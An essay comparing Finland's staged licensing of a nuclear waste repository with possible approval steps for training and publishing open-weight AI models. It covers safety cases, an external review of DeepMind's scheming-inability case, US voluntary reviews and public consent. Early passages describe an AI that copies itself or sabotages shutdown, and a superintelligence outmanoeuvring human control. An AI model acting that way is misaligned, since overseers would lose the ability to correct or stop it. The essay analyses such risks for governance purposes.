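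Publishing a model also removes most of its safeguards. A company can filter requests or ban users only while the model runs on its own servers. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, is the only protection that applies after release. The remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives when other people train the model further. Building safeguards that last is still an open technical problem.

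Training or deploying a system that could escape correction might be just as final. Such a system might copy itself to other computers or sabotage attempts to shut it down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers how people might stop an existing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. They could try to withhold resources from it, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction or switch it off. The paper finds none of these promising, because a superintelligence would anticipate the attempt and prepare for it.

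If that is right, the decisive approval has to come before training. Finland could leave its strictest safety review until the repository was almost finished because spent fuel can't resist being retrieved. Experts disagree about whether any AI system will become this hard to control, but published weights already can't be recalled.

### Who compares AI with nuclear energy?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common in politics. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the technology's early development, international security,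 international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and changes faster. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the two differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

Two papers make comparisons that are closer to licensing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) compares a company's internal use of a new model with the construction permits and operating licences for test reactors. It puts the comparison in an appendix, partly because the threats from test reactors are usually more localised. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses reactor safety limits as an example for AI.

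*A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) discusses consent to nuclear waste repositories in Finland and Sweden. In Scientific American, a former US siting official extends the lessons of repositories to climate adaptation and biodiversity. Neither work draws lessons for AI, so applying the Finnish steps to an AI model is an extrapolation from this literature.

### Who accepts an AI safety case?

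AI companies borrowed the safety case from older industries. Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has had a research programme on them since 2024.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker accepts or rejects it. In some industries the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. For an AI model in the United States, the company still makes the final decision.

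In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the assessment of six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the work and had little contact with the company. By comparison, STUK received about 13 person-years of help from experts in 2013 alone, roughly forty times as much.

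The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. The company had not defined severe harm, and had written elsewhere that the question was "the purview of society", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition. Theirs included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident.

They also found a weakness in a central premise, that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The crash was an accident rather than sabotage, but it shows how much damage one change can do when it passes ordinary checks.

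Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases more broadly for mostly arguing that a system is safe because the developer found no problems at deployment. An aircraft, by contrast, counts as safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. In Finland, finding no problem was enough for a decision in principle, when a mistake was still fairly easy to correct. Using the same standard for an open-weight release would apply the weakest Finnish test at the last moment when anyone could stop the project.

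In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it.

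Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, though it was unclear even which models it covered. If that is right, it is the closest American counterpart to a Finnish licence. But Finland's regulator, STUK, published its appraisal, while the standards for the American review are secret, so the public can't judge it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's results "entirely on the basis of institutional faith".

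### An open-weight release in six Finnish steps

Suppose an American company wants to train a model and publish its weights. The model could be very useful, but without its safeguards it might also help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows what the Finnish steps would become in this case.

| Finnish step | Counterpart for the model | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in principle | The government rules, before full-scale training, that publishing such a model is in the overall interest of society | None; the company decides |
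| Preliminary safety appraisal | A public agency looks for known reasons why a safe release is impossible | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, shortly before release |
| Municipal veto | The people who would bear the risk can refuse | None |
| Ratification | Congress votes yes or no | None |
| Construction licence | The company proves that its plans are safe enough for full-scale training | None |
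| Operating licence | The company proves that the finished model is safe enough to publish | No formal licence; possibly the unpublished framework in practice |

The company would have to apply before full-scale training, because the Finnish procedure requires a decision while a refusal would still waste little money. Posiva could not excavate large tunnels before Parliament voted. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on spending or computing power until the government had ruled. Without that limit, the company would apply with a very expensive model already finished.

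An early ruling could also define severe harm, a definition Google DeepMind left to society, and set a tolerable probability for it. STUK could check Posiva's calculations because the government had set a limit of 0.1 mSv a year. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that the project's board set comparable limits for AI. Its example is the American rule that reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years.

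Posiva knew what spent fuel contained and how fast it would decay, but an AI company can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training. The government would therefore have to approve a level of risk and check later whether the model stayed within it.

The agency's appraisal would need to cover what other people could turn the model into. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a company may publish the weights in full if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for later modifications, such as maliciously retrained versions. The company has to suspend the release if the model crosses a red line beforehand, but if it crosses one after release, the company and others can only try to limit the damage. Finland could at least dig up the canisters if Posiva's 2036 safety update revealed a serious fault.

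### Who would hold the veto?

The municipal veto is the hardest step to transfer, because a published model has no host. Anyone in the world might suffer from a biological attack, and the attacker could download the weights anywhere. Giving every exposed community a veto would stop almost everything. If ten countries each had a 90% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, all ten would agree only about a third of the time:

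0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

With fifty countries, the chance would be about 0.5%. A veto for only the developer's own country would be workable, but it would leave out most of humanity, who would also bear the risk. Kiukainen and Lappi objected to Eurajoki's veto for the same reason.

American communities do have power over data centres, the buildings whose computers train and run AI. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Voters then chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November, according to Greenwood (2026) in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. A few days later the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

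Local decisions about data centers are mostly about land, power and water. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments at local government meetings were negative, with water and electricity among the main concerns. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Jeffrey, the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, says the town passed its five-year moratorium mainly because of its water supply.

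Eurajoki's councillors also considered local matters such as jobs and tax revenue, but the repository and its radiation risk would be in the same place. Edmond can refuse a data centre, but this would not reduce its exposure to a dangerous model, because the company can train the model in another city. Many refusals might slow AI by making computing power scarce, but they would slow useful and dangerous models alike. They are also weak evidence of whether residents would consent to the release of a particular model.

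### Ratification and later licences

Ratification is easier to imagine, since Congress already exists and represents more people than any town. But Finland's Parliament took almost five months to ratify the decision of December 2000, and an AI company may replace its model in that time. Congress would do better to vote on general limits than on individual models. Finland is making a similar change. Under its new Nuclear Energy Act, Parliament will no longer vote on individual nuclear plants.

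Separate licences for training and publication would let a company gather more evidence between the two decisions. It could first use the model internally, then offer it to customers from its own servers, and only then apply to publish the weights. These stages would partly serve the purpose that ONKALO served for Posiva, since the company could still withdraw the model if it found a problem. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach that makes release depend on concrete, testable safety criteria, and a company that can't meet them must not publish.

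Ordinary customers, however, use the model with all its safeguards in place, so evidence from them would not show what could happen if an attacker removed those safeguards from the published weights. The agency itself would therefore have to attack and retrain the model before granting the last licence.

A regulator would also have to decide what to compare the model with. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other leading open models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. If similar models are already public, one more may add little risk. But a regulator that always compares a new model with the latest public one could approve a series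 of small increases in risk that add up to a large one.

The order of the steps matters as much as their content. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises an OpenAI governance plan for presenting a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, without stating their prerequisites. Finnish law sets out the order of its steps, from the council's consent to the operating licence.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he also thought more aggressive regulation might become necessary. A power to block releases, which the voluntary American review lacks, would resemble STUK's role in the later Finnish licences, but neither a host community nor a legislature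 would vote.

### Where does the comparison break down?

Besides the missing host, the greatest difference is how quickly each decision takes effect. Posiva will bury the fuel one tunnel at a time. If it finds a fault after ten tunnels, it can keep about 90% of the fuel above ground. A company can't publish a model's weights in stages and check for problems along the way, so before release it would need all the evidence that Finland could gather during disposal.

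That proof may be out of reach. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* acknowledged in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Posiva's evidence was also incomplete in 1999, but STUK and its reviewers could name the missing measurements and say which ones required tunnels. Early approval makes sense if research can be expected to answer the open questions, but if nobody knows which research would answer them, the project may gain momentum while the doubts remain.

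A related problem is that AI models change much faster than the repository did. Olkiluoto took 43 years from the first schedule to the operating licence, and the design stayed broadly the same. Companies release new versions of their models within weeks. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case note that developers are also trying to give models some of the abilities that could undermine such a case, because those abilities make the product more useful. The reviewers want each safety case to specify which observations would invalidate it. Finland might have benefited from a similar rule when Posiva changed the clay.

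Refusal would also have different consequences. Finland already had the spent fuel, so turning down the repository would have left it in storage pools. If an AI developer doesn't release a model's weights, there is no equivalent waste to look after, and people can still use the model through the developer's servers. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence from the developer than Finland demanded from Posiva in 2000.

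Rivals complicate that conclusion. Nobody else was going to bury fuel at Olkiluoto if Posiva didn't, but another company might publish a similar model. Suppose that four rivals could do so and that each has a 30% chance of going ahead within a year, independently of the others. Even if the government refuses the first company, the chance that somebody publishes such a model is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

With only one rival, the chance would be 30%. Refusal is therefore much more valuable when few companies can build the model. When many can, refusal can still give people time to fix software or prepare vaccines, for example. A national procedure would also need a way to deal with foreign developers, which Finland never needed for its own waste.

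### Proposals and current practice

The proposal closest to the Finnish decision in principle is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, printed in full in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that development would be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

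Like the Finnish government, the signatories set a safety condition and a consent condition, and meeting one doesn't make up for failing the other. But their safety condition is far stricter. Finland required only that nobody had found a reason to rule out a safe repository, whereas the statement requires wide agreement that development will be safe.

The statement doesn't name anyone to judge when its conditions are met, which would have mattered in Finland. Researchers in Stockholm still disputed how copper behaves while Posiva was building the repository, so someone would have had to decide whether their dissent prevented a broad consensus. Public buy-in can also depend on which question people are asked, since many Finns supported disposal without believing it was safe.

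Companies have meanwhile shown some self-restraint. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay.

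The delay is a real disadvantage in a competitive market, and it is sensibly timed because it comes before training. But Anthropic set the standard and will judge whether it has met it. Posiva had to wait for its licence until STUK was satisfied, whereas no outside body can make Anthropic wait to start training.

Amodei doesn't treat voluntary action as sufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of development. These would strengthen the technical checks, but they don't include public consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports parts of the plan but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

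In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Company representatives have since met the administration's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, while the dates for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They may therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards.

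The auditors could be useful if they get good access, but their position is much weaker than STUK's. The companies they examine will hire them, and the accord gives them no power to withhold a licence. They are more like the foreign experts of 1999, who could only advise, although those experts were chosen by STUK rather than Posiva.

Citizens' assemblies address consent more directly. They bring together ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, to hear experts and agree on recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, in which 40 people produced 20 proposals. In Scotland, a one-day meeting of 99 people led to a report that recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The Living Library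 summarises five designs by the group Connected by Data for global assemblies, including one that would review AI summits and scientific reports.

A citizens' assembly could correct one weakness of the Eurajoki vote, because its members would have time to study the question and hear independent experts. It would be best at questions of value, such as how to weigh medical benefits against a small chance of disaster, but poorly suited to judging whether a model's safeguards survive retraining. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, warns that support for public deliberation in general doesn't settle where assemblies are suitable.

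These assemblies advise and can't stop a release. Giving one a veto would also raise the question of why 40 people should consent for everyone else. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues from democratic theory that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and gives AI's influence on loans and university admissions as examples. That is a good argument for a right to take part, which is weaker than a right to refuse.

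### The case against requiring consent

Delay also does harm, some of it irreversible. Amodei, a former biologist, expects AI to bring great advances in medicine, and a patient who dies before a treatment arrives cannot benefit from it. Finland could keep its fuel in pools for another decade without anybody losing a comparable benefit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for strict control but lists its drawbacks, which include the loss of useful abilities, costs to industry and some risk of authoritarian control.

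This objection is weaker for open weights than for a ban on training. A hospital could use a model through the company's servers while a regulator considered whether to allow publication of the weights. The delay would mainly affect people who need to run the model privately, study its weights or avoid depending on one company. Their losses would be real, but smaller than if they had no access to the model at all.

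A consent requirement could also lead to permanent gridlock. Eurajoki could expect tax revenue from the repository, whereas the citizens of a distant country might see only risk in an American company's model. Cumbria's county council and the voters of Nidwalden each stopped a repository project that a local community was willing to host. People who believe a particular model is too dangerous will welcome a veto, but the same veto would also stop a safe model.

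Companies might try to win over whoever gives consent. TVO and Posiva sat on the working party that prepared Eurajoki's favourable statement, and the leading AI companies are much richer. Large companies could also gain from the rules themselves, because they can afford years of tests and hearings that may be too expensive for a university or a small developer. Companies that sell access to closed models would also benefit if licensing kept free models off the market.

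According to a commentary in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier, and legal definitions written for today's AI may not fit later models. A rule based on what a model can do would handle both problems better than one based on company size, but somebody would still have to keep the tests up to date.

The most difficult objection is foreign competition. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single decision under a Finnish-style procedure, with separate votes, appeals and licences, could use up that lead.

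Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States could wait on its own, so it should pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Even under this plan for an immediate pause, whether a domestic refusal stood would depend on what China did.
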